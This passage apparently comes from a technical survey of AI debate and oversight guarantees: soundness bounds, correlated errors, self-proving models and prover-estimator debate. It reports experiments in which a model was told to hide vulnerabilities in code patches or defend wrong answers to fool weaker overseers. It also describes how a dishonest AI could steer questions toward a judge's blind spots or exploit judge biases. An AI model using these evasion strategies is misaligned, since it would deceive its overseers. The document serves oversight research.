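where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is the level above which the system always picks the baseline. The baseline causes no loss, so λ falls whenever it is above λ̄ and can never exceed λ̄ + η. Losses push λ up, so this ceiling limits how many can occur. With λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 1 and η = 0.1, the average loss can exceed the target by up to 11 percentage points after 100 actions, but by only 0.11 points after 10,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations.

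Overman and Bayati tested the method, without debates, on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue. In half the cases, on average, the researchers told it to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The least thorough patch served as the baseline, and ten instances of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers.

| Policy | Vulnerable patches chosen | Issues solved |
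|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0 percent | 12.0 percent |
| Target of 5 percent | 5.0 percent | 14.3 percent |
| Target of 10 percent | 9.7 percent | 15.3 percent |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0 percent | 29.0 percent |

The method met its targets closely, but at 5 percent it kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that the most thorough patches added.

The guarantee requires a baseline that causes no loss, which is a problem when waiting does harm. Overman and Bayati's second experiment used text-based games in which sometimes every choice breaks an ethical rule, so they counted only the violations beyond those of the least bad choice. The baseline is then harmless by definition, but the guarantee covers only avoidable harm.

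A debate judge could adjust an acceptance threshold in the same way, raising it whenever an accepted claim turns out to be false. This works only if people discover the mistakes. The guarantee still holds when the observed losses are delayed or contain random errors, but an obfuscated argument that nobody refutes counts as a success and lowers the threshold. If people discover only one in ten false acceptances, a system that keeps the discovered ones to 5 percent of decisions may be making mistakes in 50 percent.

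Overman and Bayati also say the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. One disaster in 1,000 decisions is an average loss of 0.1 percent, well within a 5 percent target.

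## Guarantees that hold on average or with high probability

Some proofs about debate and related protocols limit how often dishonesty wins across a whole collection of questions, or do so only once the debaters have learned to play well. A cap on the average loss doesn't determine which decisions go wrong, so a user may still have no protection on the one question they care about.

### Five kinds of soundness

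Suppose every question x has one true and one false answer, and a dishonest debater defends the false one against an honest opponent. The dishonest debater's strategy P specifies how it responds to every question and every reply. Let e_P(x) be the probability that the judge accepts the false answer to x when the dishonest debater follows P. The verdict can vary because the protocol may involve random choices, such as which step the judge checks.

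In its strictest form, worst-case soundness means that the judge never accepts a false answer:

e_P(x) = 0 for every question x and every strategy P

Doubly-efficient debate achieves this when people answer the judge's questions reliably, because the honest challenger can always name a wrong step.

Protocols with random checks usually allow a small soundness error s:

e_P(x) ≤ s for every question x and every strategy P

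Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses Freivalds' check, an old test for matrix multiplication, as an example. To test a claim that AB = C for matrices A, B and C, the judge draws a random vector t of zeros and ones and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry in some column k. Switching the k-th number in t between 0 and 1 changes the difference between A(Bt) and Ct in that entry's row, so the two results can match for at most one of those values. The check therefore catches a wrong product at least half the time, wherever the mistake is.

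A wrong product can still pass half the time, so a bound on the soundness error does not guarantee the strictest form of soundness. But the bound covers every question, and computer scientists count it as a worst-case guarantee. If the judge repeats the check with new vectors, the probability that a wrong product passes 24 checks is at most about one in 16.8 million. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes six families of protocols with soundness errors below one in 8.4 million.

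"Every strategy" can also mean only every strategy that runs in polynomial time. Some of Chen and colleagues' protocols are sound only in this narrower sense, while others are sound against a cheating system with unlimited computing power.

Average-case soundness limits the failure rate over a distribution μ, which specifies how likely each question is:

E_{x∼μ}[e_P(x)] ≤ ε for every strategy P

Here E stands for the average. Suppose the best dishonest strategy always wins on ten of 1,000 equally likely questions and never wins on the rest. The average failure rate is 1 percent, but the judge has no protection on those ten questions.

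The bound has to hold for every dishonest strategy, and an experiment that tries only a few cannot show that it does. When Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 science questions, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of those answers. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. A better strategy than these two might get more wrong answers accepted.

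High-probability soundness requires a low failure rate on most questions:

Pr_{x∼μ}[e_P(x) ≤ s] ≥ 1 − γ for every strategy P

Here γ is the share of questions the guarantee may leave out. The example with ten bad questions meets this condition with s = 0 and γ = 1 percent, so high-probability soundness does not imply worst-case soundness either. "With high probability" can refer to either the judge's random choices or the draw of the question. A bad question stays bad even if the judge makes new random choices.

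The last kind of guarantee concerns only equilibria. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater can raise its average reward by changing its own strategy. The guarantee is that

Pr_{x∼μ}[the debater gives the true answer] ≥ 1 − ε in every equilibrium

Suppose a debater can choose which answer to defend and gets one point if the judge accepts it. Against a capable opponent, the judge accepts true answers 95 percent of the time and false ones 30 percent of the time. Telling the truth earns more points on average, so the debater gives only true answers in equilibrium. But if it lies anyway, perhaps because training stopped too early, the judge accepts 30 percent of its lies.

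Real training reaches an equilibrium only approximately. In this example, each lie lowers the debater's reward by 0.65 points on average, so a debater whose average reward is within 0.01 points of the best possible may still be lying on up to 1.5 percent of the questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove an average-case guarantee and an equilibrium guarantee for prover-estimator debate, and state that neither covers every question.

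### What an average of 1 percent allows

By Markov's inequality, if the average failure rate is at most ε, the share of questions with a failure rate of t or more is at most ε/t. With an average of 1 percent, at most 10 percent of questions can have a failure rate of 10 percent or more, because a larger share would push the average above 1 percent.

| Failure rate on a question | Largest possible share of such questions |
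|---|---|
| 10 percent or more | 10 percent |
| 50 percent or more | 2 percent |
| 100 percent | 1 percent |

The judge could therefore accept every false answer about one kind of encryption software if such questions made up 0.5 percent of the total. Those errors would be only half of the permitted failures, so the judge could still fail on about 0.5 percent of the remaining questions.

For a group that makes up a share w of the questions, the average failure rate within the group is at most ε/w. If ε is 1 percent, this limit is 20 percent for a group that makes up 5 percent of the questions. For a group that makes up 1 percent or less, the guarantee sets no limit. If a user mostly asks about one specialized subject, most of their questions may fall in such a group.

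A high-probability guarantee also bounds the average failure rate. If all but a share γ of the questions have a failure rate of at most s, the average is at most γ + (1 − γ)s. For example, if 99 percent of the questions fail at most 1 percent of the time, the average failure rate is at most 1.99 percent.

An average-case guarantee can protect every question if the average failure rate is small enough. If N questions are equally likely and their average failure rate is ε, no question can have a failure rate above Nε. To guarantee a failure rate below 1 percent on each of a million questions, the average would have to be below one in 100 million. This is rarely practical for debate, because people could ask a capable AI system far more than a million questions.

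### When the questions change

The average depends on how often each question comes up. Suppose deployment makes no question more than B times as common as it was under the original distribution μ. If ν is the new distribution, then

E_{x∼ν}[e_P(x)] ≤ B × E_{x∼μ}[e_P(x)]

The average failure rate is the sum of each question's probability times its failure rate. If no question becomes more than B times as common, the average grows by at most a factor of B. For example, if B is 20 and the original average was at most 1 percent, the new average is at most 20 percent. It reaches 20 percent if the judge always fails on 1 percent of the original questions and these make up a fifth of the new ones.

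The bound becomes useless once B reaches 100. It also does not cover questions that had zero probability under μ. If such questions make up 15 percent of those in deployment and the rest follow μ, the failure rate could be as high as 15.85 percent, since the judge might fail on every new question.

The rate can vary widely between question sets, even with the same pair of models. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model answered multiple-choice questions and a second model challenged its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the first model kept a wrong initial answer and the second accepted it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and Haiku 4.5 challenging, this happened for 7 of 47 wrong answers (15 percent) on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for 134 of 417 (32 percent) on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set. On the harder set, Haiku accepted only 25 percent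 of the correct initial answers, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was right.

*Trust but Verify* attributes the failures to the verifier's lack of subject knowledge. Zhang and colleagues consider this one possible explanation and note that the records do not show whether it is correct. Whatever the cause, a failure rate measured on the first set would have poorly predicted the rate on the second.

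A dishonest AI system might itself change the mix of questions. If it can choose which research problems to work on or how to phrase a claim, it can steer toward questions on which the judge fails. If those were 0.5 percent of the original questions, they could become all of them, a 200-fold increase in their share.

### Repeating a debate

Repeating a debate and taking the majority verdict works well when mistakes are independent. If a judge is wrong in 30 percent of debates on a question, the majority verdict is wrong 16 percent of the time with five independent debates and 2.6 percent of the time with 21. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) uses this method for a verifier that wrongly rejects up to a third of honest proofs. More than 36 ln(2/δ) runs bring the chance of a wrong majority below δ, so 191 runs are enough to bring it below 1 percent.

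If the mistakes are correlated, extra debates add less information. Suppose each of n debates gives a vote with variance v, and any two votes have correlation c. The correlation is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if the debates always succeed or fail together. The variance of the average vote is

v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n

The average of k independent votes has variance v/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

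k = n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

Statisticians call the factor 1 + (n − 1)c the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to calculate how many more students a study needs when it recruits whole seminar groups, whose members tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.1, a group of 20 students provides about as much information as seven unrelated students.

| Debates | Effective votes, c = 0.01 | Effective votes, c = 0.1 | Effective votes, c = 1 |
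|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 1 |

As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/c. A correlation of only 0.01 therefore caps it at 100, however many debates people run. (The formula describes how much the average vote varies. The exact chance of a wrong majority also depends on how the mistakes cluster.)

Debates on the same question can be correlated even if each uses new random choices, because some questions are harder to judge than others. If e(x) is the failure rate on question x and ε its average, two debates on the same randomly drawn question have the correlation

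c = Var(e(x)) / (ε(1 − ε))

The same average of 1 percent can therefore respond very differently to repetition. Suppose a judge accepts an answer only if it passes five debates, with new random choices each time:

| Failures in a single debate | Correlation c | False answers accepted after five debates |
|---|---|---|
| every question fails 1 percent of the time | 0 | 1 in 10 billion |
| a tenth of questions fail 10 percent of the time | 0.09 | 1 in a million |
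| a hundredth of questions always fail | 1 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, repetition achieves nothing. The same limit applies to medical surveys that sample several patients from each practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if all the patients in a practice are identical, measuring more than one has no advantage.

Obfuscated arguments are close to the case in the last row. In the RSA-2048 example, a new debate gives the honest side another guess, but no better idea of where the factor is. Every copy of the honest debater lacks the same knowledge, so if the judge accepts whatever nobody refutes, the debates fail together. *Trust but Verify* shows that if a false claim survives each round with probability at most q, it survives all T rounds with probability at most q^T. With q = 0.5, ten rounds reduce this bound to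 about one in 1,000. In the earlier argument with one false leaf among 1,024, q is 1,023/1,024, so ten rounds hardly reduce it.

This is why repetition can reduce a soundness error but not necessarily an average failure rate. A soundness error of one half applies to every question, so each new Freivalds check has at least an even chance of catching the mistake. An average failure rate of 1 percent doesn't guarantee any chance of catching a mistake on a particular question.

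Running debates that have less in common may help more than repeating the same debate. For disease surveys, *Sampling for malaria molecular surveillance* recommends sampling more clusters when people in the same cluster have similar outcomes. For debate, this could mean using different models or asking for separate evidence for the same claim. But different models may share a blind spot, and they may all be unable to factor RSA-2048.

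### Keeping soundness and relaxing completeness

A model that scores 90 percent on algebra tests may still get the problem a student is working on wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with self-proving models, which give an answer and then try to prove it to a verifier. The verifier is a fixed program whose writers have proved that it rarely accepts wrong answers.

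The verifier's soundness is worst-case. For any question and any model, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, even if the model knows the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. Only the model's ability to prove its answers is measured on average, by the probability β that the verifier accepts the model's answer to a question drawn from μ. Since the verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, the model must answer such a question correctly with probability at least β − s.

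Amit and colleagues tested this with greatest common divisors. For 30 and 42 the answer is 6, and a model can prove it by giving the numbers 3 and −2, since 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. The verifier checks this equation and that 6 divides both 30 and 42. Any common divisor of 30 and 42 also divides 3 × 30 − 2 × 42, so none can be larger than 6. No wrong answer has a valid proof, so s is zero.

They trained a small language model on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs:

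| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| answers only | 99.8 percent | not tested |
| answers and proofs | 98.8 percent | 60.3 percent |
| the same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9 percent | 78.3 percent |
| answers and proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6 percent | 96.0 percent |

The second model was right almost every time but could not prove more than a third of its answers. A user who accepted only proved answers would have rejected many correct ones but never accepted a wrong one. New kinds of questions might reduce the share of answers the model can prove, but they would not make the verifier accept wrong ones. With only average-case soundness, a change in the questions can increase false acceptances.

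Zhang and colleagues also keep worst-case soundness, but their verifier is a person who can make mistakes. The person reviews a fixed claim by asking an AI system for details and checking them. Let q be the largest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and h the smallest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

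q̄ = 1 − h(1 − q)

The review starts with an evidence score of 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the average score never rises above 1. The probability that the score ever reaches 1/δ is therefore at most δ, by an argument similar to the one that limits how many questions can have a high failure rate.

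The rounds need not be independent, as long as the bound q̄ holds in each round given everything that has happened so far, including any attempt by the AI system to adapt its answers. Drawing a new random vector each round ensures this for the q in Freivalds' check, but h depends on the person.

A true claim's chance of acceptance is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the AI system answers adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. Zhang and colleagues work through the example of a product of two 20 × 20 matrices, assuming that both chances are about 99 percent per round. They want to accept a true claim at least 90 percent of the time and a false one at most 5 percent of the time, so the score has to reach 20. The score is about 15 after four passed Freivalds checks and about 31 after five. With five checks, at most 3.3 percent of false claims and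 at least 91.1 percent of true ones pass. Requiring a sixth check would lower the guarantee for true claims below 90 percent.

The method breaks down when each check is unlikely to find a flaw. If a conference schedule has 100 requirements and violates only one, a random check finds the conflict with probability 1/100. If the person checks correctly 90 percent of the time, the claim that the schedule has no conflicts needs to pass 332 checks to reach a score of 20. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes them all is almost zero. A person who made no mistakes could check all 100 requirements once.

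Self-proving models and these human reviews both need a check with a known chance of catching any false claim. Mathematics provides one for the greatest common divisor, and a complete list of requirements provides one for the schedule. The judge in a debate about physics or a long research paper often has neither kind of check. Zhang and colleagues add that a person's average success rate is not enough to establish h, because an AI system could present accurate information in a way that makes a particular check unusually hard. Likewise, a debate judge who is right 99 percent of the time on average may have no worst-case guarantee against an argument designed to exploit the remaining 1 percent.

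## Prover-estimator debate

Debaters who argue about physics have no equivalent of Freivalds' check, so the honest debater still has to find the false step itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to remove that requirement. The prover answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims, and the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover scores by showing that one of these probabilities is wrong, in proportion to the error. An estimator that knows an argument is flawed, but not where, can give every subclaim a small chance of being false.

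A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the 2025 definition of stability, the condition that determines which true claims the protocol can accept.

### How the debate runs

The debaters split a claim into subclaims a fixed number of times, d. Everyone knows beforehand how the answers to the subclaims decide the claim, for example by requiring all or most subclaims to be true. The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ each round.

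1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator states the probability that it is. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no. The prover earns 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high.
3. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference times the current stake. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount.
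5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the current claim.
6. After the last split, the judge decides the chosen leaf. The prover gains or loses the difference between the verdict, counted as 1 or 0, and the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. With ρ = 4 and five splits, the first reward is at most 1/4,096. The stakes are 1/1,024, 1/256, 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the five splits, and 1 for the leaf. The evidence for the leaf comes from a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate, so the prover cannot tailor that evidence to the path the debate took.

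In the older recursive game, the challenger chose where to look. Here the prover chooses, so the estimator never has to locate a flaw.

### Hiding a flaw no longer pays

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Nine are true, and neither debater knows which one is false. In the older game, a challenger would pick a true subclaim and lose nine times out of ten.

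The estimator gives the claim a 0 percent chance of being true and treats exactly one of the ten subclaims as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim therefore has a 90 percent chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4. If the estimator had treated the subclaims as independent, the probability that all ten were true would have been 35 percent, and a prover who had called 0 percent too low would have gained the difference. This is why the estimator gives probabilities for combinations of answers.

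The prover now picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low. If that subclaim is a leaf, the prover gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero. If the prover instead splits the subclaim into ten more and hides the flaw again, the estimator gives each a 1 percent chance of being false, and whichever one the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only one percentage point.

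Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer expects bugs but cannot say where they are, and the programmer probably cannot either.

The calculation fails if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. The prover can then pick the false subclaim, say that 90 percent is too high, and gain 0.9 by exposing its own mistake. With ρ = 4 and one split, an honest prover facing an honest estimator gets only 1/16, so the prover does much better by lying. Irving's safeguard is to use similar models as debaters and let the estimator examine the prover's thoughts or context. For instance, if the prover planted the flaw, its context may show where it is.

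The proof also assumes that the prover and estimator are equally able. It lets the estimator consult the prover at every step of its calculation, so the estimator can learn anything the prover can work out. Chen and colleagues doubt that equal ability is realistic.

### Probabilities that pass for the truth

The ten-subclaim example is easy because the flaw is equally likely to be in any subclaim. The proof has to cover every way a prover might build an argument, which it does using indistinguishability, a notion from cryptography and learning theory.

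Take many questions from some distribution, and for each one prepare two sets of answers to the subclaims. One contains the true answers, and the other is a random draw from the estimator's probabilities. A test f is a short calculation that looks at a question, its subclaims, the estimator's probabilities and one set of answers. It may consult the prover a few times, and it returns a number between −1 and 1. The estimator's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, up to δ, if every such test satisfies

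|average of f on true answers − average of f on drawn answers| < δ

For example, suppose the questions are about large numbers that nobody can factor, and each subclaim is that one of ten intervals contains no factor. The true answers mark the interval that contains the smaller factor, while the drawn answers mark a random one. If each interval is equally likely to contain the smaller factor, a test could distinguish the two sets only if it revealed something about where that factor lies.

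Indistinguishability limits the prover's reward. If the estimator's probabilities were exactly right, the prover would gain nothing on average, whatever subclaim and direction it chose. The reward is easy to calculate with a few calls to the prover, so it counts as one of the tests. Its average on the true answers must therefore be within δ of its average on answers drawn from the estimator's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add up these differences over all rounds and find that the prover gains at most (2d + 1)δ from obfuscation.

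Only the first reward remains. The prover receives it for agreeing with a draw from the estimator's initial probability. Since this draw is also indistinguishable from the truth, the prover agrees with the draw about as often as it answers correctly.

### An estimator that exists but that nobody can build this way

The proof also has to show that an estimator with such probabilities need not be much larger than the prover. It constructs one by repeated correction:

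1. Start by giving every combination of answers the same probability. With ten subclaims there are 1,024 combinations.
2. Look for a test that tells the estimator's answers from the true ones by at least δ.
3. Shift probability toward the combinations that reduce this difference, and adjust the result so that the probabilities still add up to 1.
4. Repeat until no test succeeds.

This is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for learning from a sequence of errors. Its known convergence rate means the number of corrections is at most proportional to 2^q/δ², or about ten million for ten subclaims and a δ of 1 percent, ignoring constant factors. The finished estimator applies the same corrections to each new question.

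Nobody can carry out the construction for a hard problem, because choosing each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, and training would have to find it some other way. In the 2025 discussion, Jacob Pfau asked whether Barnes was objecting that the existence of small estimators might be too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes replied about the original physics examples instead, and Irving's replies did not settle the point either.

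Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against an opponent that has adapted to it. The estimator has to adapt because the right probabilities depend on the prover's current strategy, but the extra updates don't guarantee that it will. If it doesn't, some subclaims will have badly wrong probabilities, and a prover that discovers which ones can again profit from lying. Brown-Cohen and Irving also thought the rules as written might be too restrictive for a working training algorithm.

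The size limit itself is generous. It is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where n is the length of the question and η is the amount by which the prover may still beat the estimator. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims, 32,768 for five and about 1.1 billion for ten. For a single split into 99 studies, it has 90 digits. The theorem therefore treats q as a small constant, and the prover has to spread a long list over several rounds. A trained estimator might need far less than the proof allows, since a neural network would not have to store a separate number for each combination.

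### Stability

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose a true claim rests on ten subclaims, all true. The estimator argues the claim is false because exactly one of the ten is false, and gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Even if the prover correctly judges all ten to be true, it can only show that one probability is ten percentage points too low. If every subclaim again rests on ten others, five splits reduce the error in any one probability to 1 in 100,000.

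With ρ = 4, the prover in this debate earns 1/100,000. It would have earned 1/4,096, about 24 times as much, against an honest estimator, so the estimator gains by lying. This happens because the errors shrink faster than the stakes grow.

Stability limits how fast they can shrink. Suppose somebody replaces the correct answers to the subclaims with random ones, in such a way that each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may be related to each other in any way. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such replacement, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most

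ρ × ε

The condition must hold at every split the debate might reach. Li and colleagues' sensitivity measure, which uses the same letter, is mathematically equivalent.

Suppose 400 of 600 studies show that a drug works, and the claim is that most of them do. The claim becomes false if at least 100 of the 400 are wrong. Reversing 100 of the 400 at random makes each study wrong with probability 1/4 and the claim false with certainty, so ρ must be at least 4. A ρ of 4 is also enough. If each of the 400 is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of wrong ones is at most 400ε. The claim is false only when at least 100 are wrong, which happens with probability at most 400ε/100 = 4ε.

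A conjunction of q steps is wrong if any step is wrong. If each step is wrong with probability ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most qε, the sum of the steps' error probabilities. The conclusion reaches this limit when exactly one step, chosen uniformly at random, is wrong, because each step is then wrong with probability 1/q and the conclusion is always wrong. The conjunction therefore has ρ = q.

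With a stable argument, the growth in the stakes exactly offsets the shrinking errors. Suppose the claim about the drug is true, ρ is 4 and there is one split:

| What the estimator does | Agreement with the draw | Inconsistency at the split | Error at the leaf | Prover's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true probabilities throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Gives the claim 20 percent, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
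| Gives the claim 20 percent and the 400 supporting studies 80 percent each | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2125 |

In the second row, the claim's probability jumps from 20 to 100 percent, and the prover gains 0.8 times the stake of 1/4, or 0.2. In the third row, the estimator stays consistent by lowering its probability for each supporting study by 20 points, and the prover gains 0.2 at the leaf, where the stake is 1. The estimator loses 0.15 by lying in either case.

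### Conjunctions and the physics debates

Barnes objected in 2025 that the stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a conjunction or a proof that needs all its steps. As Barnes read the definition at the time, a claim's error had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. The corrected definition allows a claim's error to be up to ρ times that largest error, so a conjunction now qualifies with ρ = q.

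The protocol can reward a true conjunction, but doing so takes no less effort than checking every step. If every split is a conjunction of q subclaims, ρ^d equals q^d, the number of leaves in the tree. If the prover halves a million-step proof 20 times, ρ is 2 and the protocol guarantees an honest prover a payoff of only about one in two million. Barnes's objection therefore still holds as an objection about effort.

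Barnes also thought that the protocol did not solve the original physics examples. Judging by the numbers in those debates, the estimator's errors on each leaf may be too small for a judge to detect. If a conclusion depends on 32 leaves all being true, a dishonest estimator can declare it false and still give every leaf a 97 percent chance of being true. A judge who wrongly rejects 3 percent of true leaves could not show that the estimator was wrong, and Barnes and Christiano found disagreements of about this size in their honest arguments.

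Irving agreed that obfuscated arguments remain a concern and wanted datasets designed to provoke them, because he thought most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. For Barnes, the key factor is how quickly a judge exploring the tree learns which debater is dishonest. A less stable argument can still be acceptable if it is compact.

Irving added a third requirement, that the prover must know the answers to its own subclaims. Without this requirement, stability would be easy to get. Mathematicians can re-encode a problem as a new set of questions so that one wrong step changes a large share of the answers, and sampling then finds errors easily. But a prover that can solve the original problem may not be able to answer the new questions.

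Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters give machine-checkable proofs of mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This would not help with a long physics argument in ordinary language, which one wrong step can invalidate but which is hard to formalize.

### Where stable arguments could come from

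Brown-Cohen and Irving reported a proof that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at its leaves. The construction derives from John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, which repeats each part and takes the majority output.

Suppose an argument has ten steps, each based on a single source that is wrong 10 percent of the time. The probability that all ten steps are right is 35 percent. With five independent sources per step and a majority vote, each step is wrong only 0.9 percent of the time, and the probability that all ten are right rises to 92 percent. If the five sources for each step always err together, that probability falls back to 35 percent.

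Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent, which remains an open question. AI-written evidence may make this harder. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), shared weights, data and training may make the outputs of AI systems more correlated than those of people. For example, five literature reviews by copies of one model might all misread the same study. The paper's forum version lists the lack of a good method for combining correlated evidence as a reason debate may not work.

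Their proof from 2025 used the old definition. Under the corrected one, extra sources for each step do not make a chain of ten steps stable. The split into ten steps still has ρ = 10, because the definition allows any relationship between errors, and a dishonest estimator can claim that one step fails because several of its sources are bad at once. ρ is lower only if the conclusion can survive the failure of many subclaims. An argument with three separate lines of evidence, any two of which are enough, has ρ = 1.5 when split into those lines. But if each line is a chain of ten steps, splitting a line into its steps gives ρ = 10 again.

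### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem has two halves. For completeness, suppose that on all but a share γ of the questions the prover can answer every subclaim that might come up, and that on all but a share γ its argument is ρ-stable. Then an honest prover can make sure that, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions,

average payoff ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

This holds against an estimator of any size, and the average is only over the protocol's random draws.

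For soundness, every prover strategy has an estimator within the size limit that keeps the prover's payoff, averaged over the questions, to

average payoff ≤ P(correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where P(correct) is the share of questions on which the prover gives the right answer. A prover that is right on 90 percent of questions earns at most 90 percent of the honest payoff, plus η.

Only the first half requires stability. The proof of the second half needs the estimator's probabilities to be indistinguishable from the truth, which is possible however fragile the prover's argument is. Without stability, an honest prover may earn too little, leaving true claims unproven, but a dishonest prover with a fragile argument still earns nothing extra. The protocol is therefore safe to use even if we don't know whether the arguments are stable, provided that training finds the estimator and the judge is right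 about the leaves.

A second theorem describes what training should lead to. It concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then makes its best response. Suppose the prover lacks answers on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions and lacks stable arguments on at most the same share. Suppose also that neither debater could gain ε/ρ^(d+1) or more by changing its strategy. Then

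P(correct) > 1 − 5ε

Of the 5ε, 2ε covers questions on which the prover has no suitable argument, one ε covers the estimator's imperfection, and 2ε covers training that stops slightly short of equilibrium. If ε is 1 percent, the prover is right on more than 95 percent of questions. This is an average-case guarantee, so the prover's errors may all concern one subject.

The conditions become severe as ρ grows. With five splits and ε = 1 percent:

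| | ρ = 4 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prover's guaranteed payoff | 1/4,096 | 1 in a million |
| Debates before training gets a useful signal, roughly ρ^d | 1,024 | 100,000 |
| Largest share of questions without a stable argument | 1 in 409,600 | 1 in 100 million |

The figure in the last row is so small because an honest prover can lose up to about one point on a question without a stable argument, which is as much as it earns on 4,096 other questions combined. Researchers in few fields could promise that only one question in 409,600 lacks a stable argument.

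The tolerance η has to shrink along with the honest payoff, which makes the estimator larger. For ρ = 4, ten subclaims per split, five splits and ε = 1 percent, the limit on the estimator's size is about 4.5 × 10^22 times the length of the question, ignoring constant factors. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe the two debaters as using comparable computing power, which is true in the theory when q, d, ρ and ε are constants. For the example values above, the proof does not show that a practical estimator exists.

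### The prover's payoff as a warning sign

The soundness half also works in reverse. If the prover's average payoff against a good estimator is v, the share of right answers is at least

(v − η) × ρ^(d+1)

With ρ = 4, five splits and η equal to 1 percent of the honest payoff, a prover that earns 95 percent of the honest payoff is right on at least 94 percent of questions. A prover that earns half of it is guaranteed to be right on only 49 percent. Developers can therefore detect failed training without knowing any correct answers, by checking whether the payoff is well below 1/4,096. If it is, the prover may be lying, or it may be honest but have only unstable arguments or subclaims it cannot answer. Developers cannot tell which from the payoff, but they should not rely on the answers in any of these cases.

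A normal payoff is less informative, because it may come from a weak estimator. Suppose an estimator gives a leaf a probability of 50 percent when the prover knows the answer. The prover then gains 0.5, which is 2,048 times the honest payoff. If the estimator made this mistake once in 2,048 debates, a prover that lied on every question and otherwise earned nothing would reach the normal average. Developers would therefore have to look at how the payoffs are distributed. An honest prover facing an honest estimator earns the same small amount every time, while this liar earns almost all of its payoff in a few debates.

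### When the judge is biased

All these results treat the judge's answers at the leaves as the truth. Charlie Steiner objected that the prover can choose subclaims that appeal to the judge's biases. The estimator could try to predict the judge's answers instead of the truth, but a biased judge's answers may be inconsistent with each other.

Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, one of them false, but all worded so that the judge would accept them. With ρ = 4 and a single split, the estimator has three main options. It can give each subclaim 100 percent, as the judge would, but give the claim 0 percent and lose 0.25 for the inconsistency. It can give each subclaim 90 percent and lose 0.1 at the leaf. Or it can give the claim and all the subclaims 100 percent and lose only the first reward, 0.0625. The estimator does best by accepting the false claim, so the lying prover earns the same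 reward as an honest one would.

Irving replied that protocols might be able to provide some of the resistance to such errors, and pointed to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The paper proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim choose kinds of questions on which to overrule the judge, as long as these make up at most a small share ε of all questions. Anyone defending a claim then needs an argument that survives errors on any such set of questions.

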